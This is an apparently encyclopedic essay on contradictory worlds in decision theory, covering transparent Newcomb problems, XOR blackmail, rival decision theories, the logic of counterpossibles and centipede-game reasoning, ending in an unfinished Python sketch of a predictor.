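# Contradictory worlds in decision theory: reasoning about situations that one's own choice rules out

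## Predictors, decision theories and what makes a world contradictory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about the results of its choice. Many of the disputed problems in the field involve a predictor, which is a being or program that forecasts what the agent will choose, often by simulating the agent, and acts on that forecast. In some of these problems, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do in a particular situation, and what the agent would do there is the reason the situation never occurs. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent has any reason to care how it would act in such a situation.

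Suppose an agent can see into two boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Earlier, a predictor that never errs decided whether to fill the large box, leaving it empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Now suppose the agent sees that the large box is empty and takes only that box.

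Suppose the agent sees that the large box is empty and takes only that box, leaving with nothing instead of $1,000. Since the large box is empty, the predictor must have forecast that this agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The agent took only one, so the forecast was wrong. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor never errs, so the situation cannot occur. If an agent would take only the large box even on seeing it empty, the predictor foresees this and fills the box.

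A *contradictory world* is a described situation that cannot be real, given the rules of the problem and what the agent would do in it. An agent is *forcing the contradiction* if it is disposed to act in a described situation in a way that means the situation could not have arisen. Here that looks profitable, because the agent does badly in the world it rules out. It also looks absurd, because someone looking at an empty box can hardly hope to make it have been full all along.

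### The decision problems

The open boxes descend from Newcomb's problem, which takes its name from the physicist William Newcomb and which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, the agent cannot see into the large box. The predictor puts $1,000,000 there if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it forecasts that the agent will take both ("two-boxing"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results:

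| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But with a reliable predictor, most one-boxers end up in the left-hand column and most two-boxers in the right-hand one.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some rules that most accounts of Newcomb's problem leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Once it has filled the large box or left it empty, nobody can change the contents. The agent then has plenty of time to think, and may reach a view it did not hold when the predictor examined it. Neal writes R for the probability that the prediction is correct, and assumes R is the same whether the agent takes one box or two. Yudkowsky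 and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 99%.

Transparent Newcomb keeps the same sums of money but lets the agent see inside both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Gary Drescher's 2006 work. They use what *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calls the full-box version, in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The case above is the empty-box version, in which the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Each version is named after the state of the large box for which the predictor predicts the agent's choice, and what the agent would do on seeing the other state doesn't affect the contents.

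The rules mention what the agent *would* do on seeing something because, once the boxes are open, a predictor can't always act on a correct forecast of what the agent *will* do. Suppose a contrary agent takes both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty. A predictor can't fill the large box exactly when this agent will one-box, because the agent takes both boxes if the predictor fills it and one-boxes if the predictor doesn't. A *conditional prediction* avoids this problem by forecasting what the agent would do if shown a given observation, whether or not anyone ever shows it that observation. Such a prediction exists for every agent, including the contrary one.

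The last problem has no boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised XOR blackmail, whose name comes from the logician's "exclusive or": one or the other but not both. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter demands $1,000 and explains when the predictor sends it, namely if and only if exactly one of these holds:

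- there are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and she will refuse on receiving it.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* puts the chance of termites at 1%. An agent who would pay on receiving the letter gets it whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time. An agent who would refuse gets it only when the house has termites, which is 1% of the time. Whether the agent would pay has no effect on whether the house has termites.

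### Four decision theories

Three of the theories in this dispute score acts with the same basic formula. The agent lists the possible states of the world, multiplies the value of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state *if* the agent performs the act, and adds up the results. The theories differ in how they interpret the "if". Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three formulas in the same form, with *a* for an act, *s* for a state and *u* for the value of the outcome.

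Under **evidential decision theory** (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world:

$$U_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

An EDT agent uses the indicative "if" of ordinary evidence. It asks, "If it turns out that I take one box, how likely is it that the box is full?" Against Newcomb's predictor at 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

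Under **causal decision theory** (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation:

$$U_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid \text{do}(\text{Act}=a))\,u(a,s)$$

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act to *a* directly, updating whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged. This "if" introduces a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would be the case if something false were true. Here, the counterfactual is about what I would get if I were to take one box, with everything outside my influence just as it is. The contents of the large box are outside the agent's influence. If *p* is the probability that the large box is full, one-boxing scores $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing scores exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

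Under **functional decision theory** (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that is best, given everything that depends on that output:

$$U_{\text{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid \text{do}(\text{FDT}(P,G)=a))\,u(a,s)$$

Here *P* stands for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what, including dependences that are logical rather than causal. The "if" is now about an algorithm, so the agent asks what else would be different if the procedure it is running were to return *a* on these inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if one gave a different answer, the other would too. Likewise, the prediction would be different if the agent's procedure returned a different output. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes, with the same expected values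 as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The two theories disagree in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses.

**Updateless decision theory** (UDT) evaluates policies instead of individual acts. A *policy* gives an action for every observation the agent might receive, so transparent Newcomb has four: take one box or two on seeing a full box, combined with one or two on seeing an empty one. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, the ones it holds before any observation, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the theory to Wei Dai. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents it as an algorithm that computes, without using any input, the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, then applies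 the best mapping to whatever input arrives.

Once the boxes are open, this treatment of observations matters more than anything else. An EDT or CDT agent who sees a full box adds "the box is full" to its beliefs and asks which act is best given that belief. A UDT agent uses what it sees only to look up which act its plan prescribes. FDT is similar to UDT. An FDT agent who sees a full box considers what would follow if its procedure returned one answer or another *on the input "full"*, and in some of those hypotheticals the box was never full. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred formal version of FDT also ranges over policies.

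### Three things that "impossible" can mean

People on both sides call the troublesome worlds impossible, but the word covers at least three different things.

**A fixed program gives another output.** If a program returns "two boxes" on a certain input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "one box" on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048, Yudkowsky and Soares's example, to equal anything but 7336. A counterfactual that begins "if this program had returned one box" therefore supposes a mathematical falsehood, which makes it a *counterlogical*. Counterlogicals are a type of *counterpossible*, the philosophical term for a counterfactual with an impossible supposition.

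The FDT formula contains a counterlogical for every output that the procedure does not return. Levinstein and Soares accept this, and accept that nobody has a full theory of how to evaluate counterlogicals. The gap is serious because, on a standard account, every counterfactual whose supposition holds in no possible world is true.

Whether my algorithm could have given a different output depends on what "my algorithm" refers to. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings. If the phrase names the particular function I actually run, a different output is mathematically impossible. If it means whichever function I happen to run, the supposition that it gives a different output is merely false, because I might have run a different function. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, had already wondered why functional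 decision theory needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, when it could suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses A. Kocurek thinks the first reading rarely fits humans, who do not know their own decision procedure, but may fit artificial agents with access to their source code.

**An observation conflicts with a perfect predictor's rule** when the agent takes only the empty box. Each part of the story is possible on its own, since boxes can be empty and people can leave money behind. The contradiction appears only when one combines the rule, the predictor's infallibility, what the agent sees and what the agent does. One can find the contradictory worlds in every problem described so far by the same method.

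| Problem, with a perfect predictor | What cannot happen |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The large box is full and the agent takes both; or it is empty and the agent takes only that box |
| Transparent Newcomb, empty-box version | The agent sees the large box empty and takes only that box |
| Transparent Newcomb, full-box version | The agent sees the large box full and takes both |
| XOR blackmail | The letter arrives, there are termites, and the agent pays; or it arrives, there are none, and she refuses |

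In the transparent empty-box version, the contradictory world is the worst outcome in the problem because the agent wins nothing. In the transparent full-box version, it is the best outcome because the agent wins $1,001,000, but an agent who would take that amount never faces a full box.

A choice can conflict with the predictor's rule even if the agent is not a program. If a creature's choices follow no algorithm but a perfect predictor is stipulated, the creature still cannot see an empty box in the empty-box version and take only that box. Counterlogicals can also arise with imperfect predictors, since an FDT agent facing a predictor that is right 99% of the time still has to suppose that its own procedure returns something other than what it actually returns. In practice the two tend to occur together, which is probably why people confuse them.

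They differ in how their formulas handle a contradictory world. EDT uses conditional probability, the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. Suppose an EDT agent in the full-box version is sure that the predictor is perfect, has seen that the box is full, and considers taking both boxes. Taking both now has probability zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives the act no score.

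CDT does yield a score, but the world it scores can be one in which a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent called Carl, who has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor and gone home with $1,000. When asked what he would have got by taking one box, Carl says he would have got nothing, because the large box was empty. In the world he describes, the predictor wrongly forecast that he would take both. An FDT agent keeps the forecast consistent with the act, but to do so it has to suppose that a function returns something other than its actual output, which is mathematically impossible. UDT gives the contradictory world no weight, because a policy of taking the empty box never leads to an empty box. But a UDT agent that is itself a fixed program still has to suppose, for every policy it rejects, that the program implements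 that policy, when in fact it does not.

When a predictor can err, a situation can be very improbable without being contradictory. If the predictor in the empty-box version is right 99% of the time, it will misjudge about 100 of every 10,000 agents who would take only the empty box. Those 100 see an empty box, take it and get nothing. They are unlucky, but their situation is not contradictory, because a complete and consistent description of the world includes them, their situation has a positive probability, and conditional probabilities given it are well defined. Any recommendation a theory makes for such agents therefore has a real cost for somebody.

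*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* includes a noisy predictor of this kind for the full-box version. With probability ε, it fills the large box even for an agent who would take both boxes on seeing it full. If ε is positive but small, that agent is unlikely to see a full box, but it can happen. Her seeing one is contradictory only if ε is exactly zero. A long record of success is not enough to make it contradictory, because a predictor that has been right a thousand times in a row may still be wrong the next time. The predictor's accuracy has to be part of the problem's rules.

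Some decision theorists deny that a perfect predictor should change the agent's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the view that one-boxing becomes clearly rational once the prediction is certain to be right. On its account, two-boxing would still have paid $1,000 more, so the character of the problem stays the same. Arif Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), whose abstract appears on PhilPapers' *Causal Decision Theory* page, describes the belief that infallibility matters as a cognitive illusion. Both arguments concern the original problem, in which the agent chooses without seeing the contents of the large box, and they may well be right about it. EDT and CDT certainly disagree even when the predictor is imperfect, since with the usual sums the EDT formula favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%. When the boxes are open, though, moving from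 an almost perfect predictor to a perfect one makes it impossible for the agent to see something they could otherwise have seen, and arguments about the original problem don't change that.

Perfect predictors may also be hard to build. Neal argues that Newcomb's problem could be staged today with merely good predictions, using statistical patterns in how people choose, but that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If so, any such predictor that a person faces soon will be able to err, and a surprising observation will be evidence that it has. The strict contradiction arises only in idealised problems, and perhaps for programs whose code a predictor can run.

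Both sides agree that, in these idealised problems, the world in which the agent sees an empty box and takes only that box has zero probability, so nobody ever wins or loses money there. They also agree that whether the large box holds $1,000,000 depends on what the agent would do in that world. They disagree about whether a choice can be guided by what would happen in a world that cannot be real.

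## Impossible suppositions in logic and in games

Long before Drescher, logicians and game theorists had to reason about situations that could not be real. Logicians wanted to know when "if A were so, B would be so" is true, including when A is impossible. Game theorists wanted to work out how rational players behave, and their standard method depends on what a player would do at points in a game that rational players never reach.

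### Why every counterpossible comes out true

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started from a test proposed by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. You believe "if A, then B" if you would believe B after adding A to your beliefs and changing whatever else you must to stay consistent. Stalnaker turned this test for belief into a condition for truth by replacing the adjusted beliefs with a *possible world*, a complete way things could have been. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest world where A holds, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world. "If she had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match, because in the closest world where she strikes it, the match is still dry and lights.

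If A is impossible, no possible world makes A true, so there is none in which to check whether B holds. Stalnaker therefore added to his model an "absurd world", in which contradictions and all their consequences are true, and used it only for such cases. Since everything is true in the absurd world, "if A, then B" is then true for any B.

The philosopher David Lewis reached the same result in 1973 without an absurd world. He allowed several worlds to tie for nearest, and counted the conditional as true when B holds in all of the nearest worlds where A holds. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek's survey of the debate, gives the example that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants if the office contains no zebras. It also quotes Lewis's comment on impossible suppositions: "If that were so, anything you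 like would be true!"

Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts make every counterfactual with an impossible supposition true, which is awkward for anyone who chooses by comparing counterfactuals. If a program refuses to pay when it receives the letter in XOR blackmail, then paying is a mathematically impossible output for that code on that input. "If I paid, I would gain" and "if I paid, I would lose" are therefore both true. Ordinary counterfactuals can rank acts because two such claims exclude each other when the supposition is possible, but here both hold, so they give the program no way to rank paying against refusing.

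The problem gets worse when the agent calculates expected utilities. The formulas for CDT and FDT can be read as weighting each state by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I did *a*, *s* would be the case". Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has read its own code, is certain that it returns "one box", and expects $1,000,000. Returning "two boxes" is impossible, so the agent is certain of every counterfactual that begins with it. "If I returned two boxes, the large box would be full" and "if I returned two boxes, the large box would be empty" each get weight 1. Two-boxing therefore scores $1,001,000 plus $1,000, or $1,002,000, and beats one-boxing. If the agent splits the empty state into "empty and raining" and "empty and dry", two-boxing gains another $1,000. The weights don't add up to 1, and the score depends on how finely the agent divides the states.

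Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, shows how little one has to assume to get vacuous truth. Write |A| for the set of possible worlds where A is true, and A □→ B for "if A were so, B would be so". When we evaluate the conditional, all that should matter about B is which of the A-worlds are B-worlds, so for some function *f*:

$$|A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B| = f(|A|,\ |A|\cap|B|)$$

If A is impossible, both sets on the right are empty whatever B is, so every conditional with an impossible supposition has the same truth value. One of these conditionals is "if A were so, A would be so", which has to be true, so they are all true.

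### Worlds that could not have been

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, challenged the assumption that only possible worlds matter. Mathematicians and philosophers constantly argue about claims that are necessarily true if they are true at all. If two set theorists disagree about an axiom, at least one of them believes something impossible. Yet each can work out what would follow if the other were right, and neither thinks that 1 would then equal 2.

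Nolan proposed that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. Conditionals still depend on the nearest worlds, but those worlds may now be impossible. His best-known example is Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle, a construction that later mathematicians proved impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared. Nolan counts this conditional as true, and the claim that they would have cared as false, because a world where Hobbes secretly succeeds is much more like ours than a world where everything is true. He keeps classical logic as the account of what follows from what, and changes only the rule for conditionals.

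With impossible worlds, "if I paid, I would gain" and "if I paid, I would lose" can have different truth values, but we must specify which impossible world is nearest. Suppose a program one-boxes and the predictor has filled the large box. In one impossible world, the program returns "two boxes" and the box is still full. In another, it returns "two boxes", the prediction changes to match, and the box is empty. The first world preserves more of the physical facts, while the second preserves the match between two runs of the same computation. FDT requires the second to be nearer, but the notion of similarity alone doesn't imply that it is.

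Nolan did suggest one general constraint, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which any possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible world. Impossible worlds then matter only when the supposition itself is impossible. That seems sensible, since someone who says "if I had no legs, I could not walk" is ignoring worlds where people both have and lack legs. Still, Nolan offered the condition as a conjecture about how people judge similarity, and suspected that it sometimes fails.

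Kocurek's survey reports a possible counterexample to Nolan's condition from David Vander Laan. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The counterexample is the statement "if this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano Arithmetic would be consistent". The supposition is possible, since the computer might malfunction. Under Nolan's condition we should therefore consider a world with a malfunction, where arithmetic is still consistent, and the statement is true. Most people hear it as false. They hold fixed that the program runs as written, even though this takes them to a world where arithmetic is different.

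Anyone who forecasts a program's choice from its code holds the same thing fixed, so FDT's conflict with Nolan's condition is unsurprising. Kocurek notes in his paper on FDT that the theory's counterlogical reading violates the condition, because an agent must suppose that it would still be running the same function if the function's output were different.

Allowing impossible worlds also makes some ordinary inferences invalid. An agent who imagines one-boxing wants to combine "the predictor would have forecast one box" with "the predictor would have followed its rule" and conclude "the box would have been full". This inference is safe in a possible world, but in an impossible world both premises may hold and the conclusion fail, since every rule of inference fails in some impossible world. Nolan replies that the nearest impossible worlds are mostly well behaved, with isolated exceptions,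 so the inference is usually reasonable even though it is not valid. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) shows that under Nolan's condition, the usual logic of counterfactuals returns in full whenever the supposition is possible. This protects ordinary counterfactual reasoning, but it doesn't help when we suppose that a program gives an output it cannot give.

### Is vacuous truth so bad?

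Williamson thinks the intuitions behind all this are mistaken. On his account, people evaluate counterfactuals with a rule of thumb: once they accept "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". The rule works whenever A is possible, but when A is impossible it leads people to reject something true. He compares this mistake to our reaction to the sentence "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but is true on the standard reading of "every", because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

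His best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Suppose there were a largest prime, *p*, and let *p*! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. Then *p*! + 1 would be composite, because it is larger than *p*. It would also be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it. The proof needs both statements, although they contradict each other. An account that lets us avoid drawing contradictory consequences puts such proofs at risk.

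Kocurek reports another of Williamson's arguments. Someone answers "11" to the question "what is 5 + 7?" It seems clearly false that the answer would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. The number of right answers was 0, so it would have been 1. A program's output is also a mathematical fact, so an agent that supposes a different output and reasons without restriction may likewise derive 0 = 1, and from that any payoff.

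Defenders of impossible worlds reply that context decides how far such reasoning may go. According to Berto and colleagues, people doing a proof hold the rest of mathematics fixed, but people wondering about a quiz answer or about Hobbes do not. They also point out that Williamson's rule of thumb seems to predict that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" should sound incompatible, but they don't. Williamson allows that people can override the rule when they reflect, and Kocurek remarks that this makes it hard to see what could count as evidence against him.

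Mathematical practice also supplies evidence that not all counterpossibles are true. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program stops on a given input. Mathematicians nevertheless study which other problems could be solved given the answers to it. According to Kocurek's survey, the philosopher Matthias Jenny reads these results as counterpossibles, such as "if the halting problem were solvable, the problem of telling which formulas of first-order logic are valid would be solvable too." If all such statements were true, every problem would be solvable relative to the halting problem, and much of the subject would become trivial. However, textbooks define relative solvability using a machine that can consult a list of answers, and this weakens the example because the definition contains no counterfactual.

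The examples from science have a similar weakness. According to the survey, the philosopher Peter Tan claims that diamond conducts electricity poorly because of its covalent bonds, and would have conducted better without them. This supposition is impossible, because diamond without those bonds would not be diamond. Engineers likewise reason about how water would flow if it were a continuous medium rather than a collection of molecules. Tan holds that the explanations need these statements, but a sceptic can say that they are a convenient way to teach results that could be stated without them.

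This dispute is unresolved. If Williamson is right, an agent who knows its own program must rank its options by something other than counterfactuals about its output. Conditional probability can't replace them because, as Williamson notes, B and not-B would each have probability 1 given a contradiction, when their probabilities should sum to 1. If Nolan is right, counterfactuals may rank the options, but the ranking depends on what one holds fixed, and no established practice settles that for a program's unchosen outputs.

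### A point that rational players never reach

In game theory, the trouble begins with a simple game. Peter and Mary take turns, and whoever has the turn may either *take*, which ends the game, or *pass*. The economist Robert Rosenthal described games of this form in 1981. Game theorists call them centipede games because the diagram of a long one has many legs. Here is a version with four moves.

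| Move | Player | Payoffs if that player takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | Peter 1, Mary 0 |
| 2 | Mary | Peter 0, Mary 2 |
| 3 | Peter | Peter 3, Mary 1 |
| 4 | Mary | Peter 2, Mary 4 |
| – | Nobody takes | Peter 5, Mary 3 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move. At move 4, Mary gets 4 by taking and 3 by passing, so she takes. At move 3, Peter can predict this. He gets 3 by taking and 2 by passing, so he takes. At move 2, Mary gets 2 by taking and 1 by passing, so she takes. At move 1, Peter gets 1 by taking and 0 by passing, so he takes. He ends with 1 and she ends with 0, though they would have had 5 and 3 if both had passed at every move.

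The puzzle lies in the reasoning that leads to this disappointing result. Game theorists usually assume *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Peter takes at move 1 because Mary would take at move 2, and she would take there because of what Peter would do at move 3. But if this argument is sound, a rational Peter never passes at move 1. So when Mary imagines herself at move 2, she imagines that Peter has just passed, which the argument rules out, and she still relies on his rationality to predict what he will do next.

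Move 2 is logically possible, since Peter is able to pass, but it cannot occur together with common knowledge of rationality. That combination is a contradictory world of the same kind as the empty box in front of an agent who would take only that box. Levinstein has drawn a similar comparison between backward induction and XOR blackmail. If we consider only worlds where common knowledge holds, then "if move 2 were reached, Mary would take" and "if move 2 were reached, Mary would pass" are both vacuously true, so Peter no longer has an argument for taking.

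### What would Mary believe at move 2?

The economist Reinhard Selten avoided the contradiction in a 1975 paper by assuming that a player who means to do one thing has some small chance of doing another by mistake, as if the hand trembled. Every point in the game then has a positive probability, so one can ask what is rational there without supposing anything impossible. One then lets the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero. If each slip has a probability of 1%, Mary at move 2 concludes that Peter meant to take and slipped. She expects him to take at move 3 with probability 99%, so passing is worth about 1.03 to her, while taking is worth 2. She therefore takes, and the solution by backward induction still holds. Selten's mistakes serve the same purpose as ε in the noisy version of transparent Newcomb.

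This treatment depends on the mistakes being independent of each other. Ken Binmore, an economist who criticised it in the 1980s, pointed out that a surprising move may instead be a sign of how the player thinks. In a centipede with a hundred moves, Peter might pass fifty times. If each pass were an independent slip with a probability of 1%, the probability of all fifty would be 1 in 10^100. Any reasonable observer would conclude that Peter passes on purpose. Even in the short game, passing at move 2 is better for Mary if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Peter will pass again, because she can then take 4 at move 4. If Peter can foresee that his first pass would persuade her of that, he should pass and then take 3 at move 3. Whether it is rational for him to take at the start therefore depends on how Mary would explain a first pass, which according to backward induction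 never happens.

In the early 1990s, Philip Reny formalized the worry by showing that in most games of this type, the players cannot keep a common belief in each other's rationality at every point that play might reach. If they still shared that belief at move 2, they would agree that Mary was about to take and leave Peter with 0. A rational Peter would have foreseen this and taken 1 at the start. But he passed, so the common belief cannot have survived his move.

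Robert Aumann then proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality *does* imply backward induction in games like this one. Both results are correct. Aumann required players to be rational at every point, including points they never reach, and he judged each choice by what the player knows before the game begins. Mary knows from the outset that Peter would take at move 3, and she uses that knowledge to evaluate her choice at move 2, in effect learning nothing from having got there. Each step of backward induction therefore holds.

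Stalnaker objected that this is the wrong way to evaluate a counterfactual. What Mary would rationally do at move 2 depends on what she would believe there, and surprising news changes people's beliefs. One can model this with the selection function from his 1968 theory of conditionals. In a game, the function picks the nearest world where play reaches a given point, along with whatever the players believe in that world.

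A different three-move game shows how much this can change. Peter may end the game at once with 2 for each player, or pass. Mary may then end it with 1 each, or pass. Finally, Peter chooses between 0 each and 3 each. Backward induction leads to 3 each. But suppose that Mary expects Peter to stop immediately, and that if he surprised her by passing, she would conclude that he was erratic and might well choose 0 at the end. She would then stop at 1. Peter knows this, so he stops immediately and gets 2. He would actually choose 3 over 0 if he got the chance. Both players are rational at every point, given what they would believe there, and both know this, yet they miss the outcome they both like best. Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that Aumann and Stalnaker differ precisely over whether Mary may revise her beliefs about Peter's later moves when he surprises her. If she may not, Aumann's theorem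 holds again.

This diagnosis seems right. Aumann's theorem is mathematically sound, but it determines what Mary would do by assuming that she learns nothing from the impossible news. Stalnaker lets her learn something from it, but he must give up the assumption that made it impossible. An agent who sees an empty box that a perfect predictor should have filled has the same two options.

### Striking out what a player would contradict

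All of these treatments assume that at move 2, Mary takes Peter's earlier pass as settled and asks only what to do next. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed dropping this assumption. On his view, players can regard themselves as perfectly predictable, so that if Mary were to act differently now, Peter would have foreseen it and acted differently earlier. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, turned this idea into a method for solving games. They call players who reason this way "one-boxer rational", after Newcomb's problem, and add that nobody changes the past, because Peter's move depends on Mary's counterfactually rather than causally.

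The method looks for an outcome that can survive everybody's knowing it in advance. It uses two rules, which apply at each point that play reaches, starting from the beginning:

- Strike out an outcome if the player who moves at that point has another option whose remaining outcomes are all better for that player. If the players had predicted the outcome, this player would have deviated and prevented it.
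- If all the remaining outcomes of one option are better for the player than all the remaining outcomes of the others, the player chooses that option, and the others drop out.

Their smallest example is a game of trust. If Peter refuses to deal with Mary, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can honour the deal, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses and both get 0.

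If both players knew in advance that Peter would trust and Mary would cheat, Peter would refuse, since 0 is better than −1, and the predicted outcome would not happen. No correct prediction can therefore include that outcome, which leaves Peter with a choice between 0 for refusing and 1 for trusting, so he trusts. Mary then honours the deal, because cheating would lead to the outcome already ruled out.

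This argument may seem suspect, because it rules out Mary's cheating on the grounds that Peter would refuse, and in the end Peter doesn't refuse. Fourny and colleagues answer that any proof by contradiction works this way. If "Mary cheats" leads to "Peter refuses, so Mary never gets to cheat", then "Mary cheats" is false, but nothing follows about whether Peter actually refuses.

Their game of trust is very close to the full-box version of transparent Newcomb. Peter's trust corresponds to the full box, and Mary's extra payoff for cheating corresponds to the additional $1,000. Peter trusts Mary only if he predicts that she will not exploit his trust. In both cases the tempting outcome is a contradictory world, and the player gives it up because anyone who would take it never gets the chance.

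The same two rules take Peter and Mary all the way through the centipede:

1. At move 1, strike out the outcome where Mary takes at move 2. It gives Peter 0, and he would prevent it by taking 1.
2. Every remaining outcome after a pass gives Peter at least 2, so he passes. At move 2, Mary's taking is already gone, so she passes.
3. At move 3, strike out the outcome where Mary takes at move 4. It gives Peter 2, and he would prevent it by taking 3.
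4. Passing now leads only to 5 for Peter, so he passes. Mary passes too, and they finish with 5 and 3.

Some outcomes can be struck out only after others. In a more complicated game from the same paper, Peter's first option gives him −1 or 1, and his second gives him 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The −1 is struck out first, because every outcome of the second option is better. The first option is then certain to give him 1, which is better than 0, so the 0 can be struck out too.

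Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in a finite game of this kind, where the players see every earlier move, chance plays no part and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. Backward induction can select an outcome that is worse for both players than another, as it does in the centipede game.

The result is weaker when the players move at the same time. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) repeatedly strikes out any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee among the remaining outcomes. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so he strikes out the two outcomes in which a player gets 0. Cooperating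 then guarantees 2, so he also strikes out mutual defection, and the players cooperate.

But the procedure can eliminate every outcome. Suppose two friends choose between two cafés, with payoffs of 3 and 2 if they meet at the first and 2 and 3 if they meet at the second. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 0 and 1, and if each goes to the other's, they get 1 and 0. Each friend can secure 1, which eliminates both outcomes where they miss each other, since one of them gets 0. One friend can now secure 3 by choosing the first café, which eliminates meeting at the second, and the other can secure 3 by choosing the second, which eliminates meeting at the first. No outcome is left, so the game has no equilibrium of this kind. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the equilibrium to games where players see only some of the earlier moves. Simultaneous games are a special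 case of these, so the extended equilibrium can also fail to exist.

This establishes less about what anyone ought to do than the payoffs suggest. In the view of Fourny and colleagues, one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make opposite assumptions about whether the prediction would have been different if the choice had been. They do not accuse ordinary game theorists of an error. Fourny adds that players need only believe they are transparent to each other for the equilibrium to come about. Both players have to believe it, however. If Peter trusts Mary but she regards his move as already fixed, she takes 2 and he loses 1.

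*Contingent Free Choice* (2019), which solves the trust game under the name of the promise game, points out that the equilibrium also leaves decisions undefined off the path the players actually follow. Decisions on the path are enough for the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, where the predictor forecasts what an agent who leaves the $1,000 actually does. In the empty-box version, an agent who would take only the empty box finds the box full. The predictor filled it because of a choice that lies off the path, which a method that works only with the path cannot represent.

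## How a simulated agent can meet a situation that never occurs, 2009 to 2019

In the empty-box version, a choice that the agent never gets to make still determines how much money it wins. Writing the predictor as a program is the easiest way to see how. Writers on the forum LessWrong developed this approach between 2009 and 2019, and argued about whether it removes the contradiction or only hides it.

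### The predictor as a program

Let the agent be a function that takes a description of the large box, "full" or "empty", and returns "one" or "both". The predictor can run this function on either description.

```
def predictor(agent, test):
    if agent(test) == "one":
        return "full"               # put in $1,000,000
    else:
        return "empty"

def game(agent, test):
    box = predictor(agent, test)    # first call: the forecast
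    choice = agent(box)             # second call: the real choice
    return payoff(box, choice)
```

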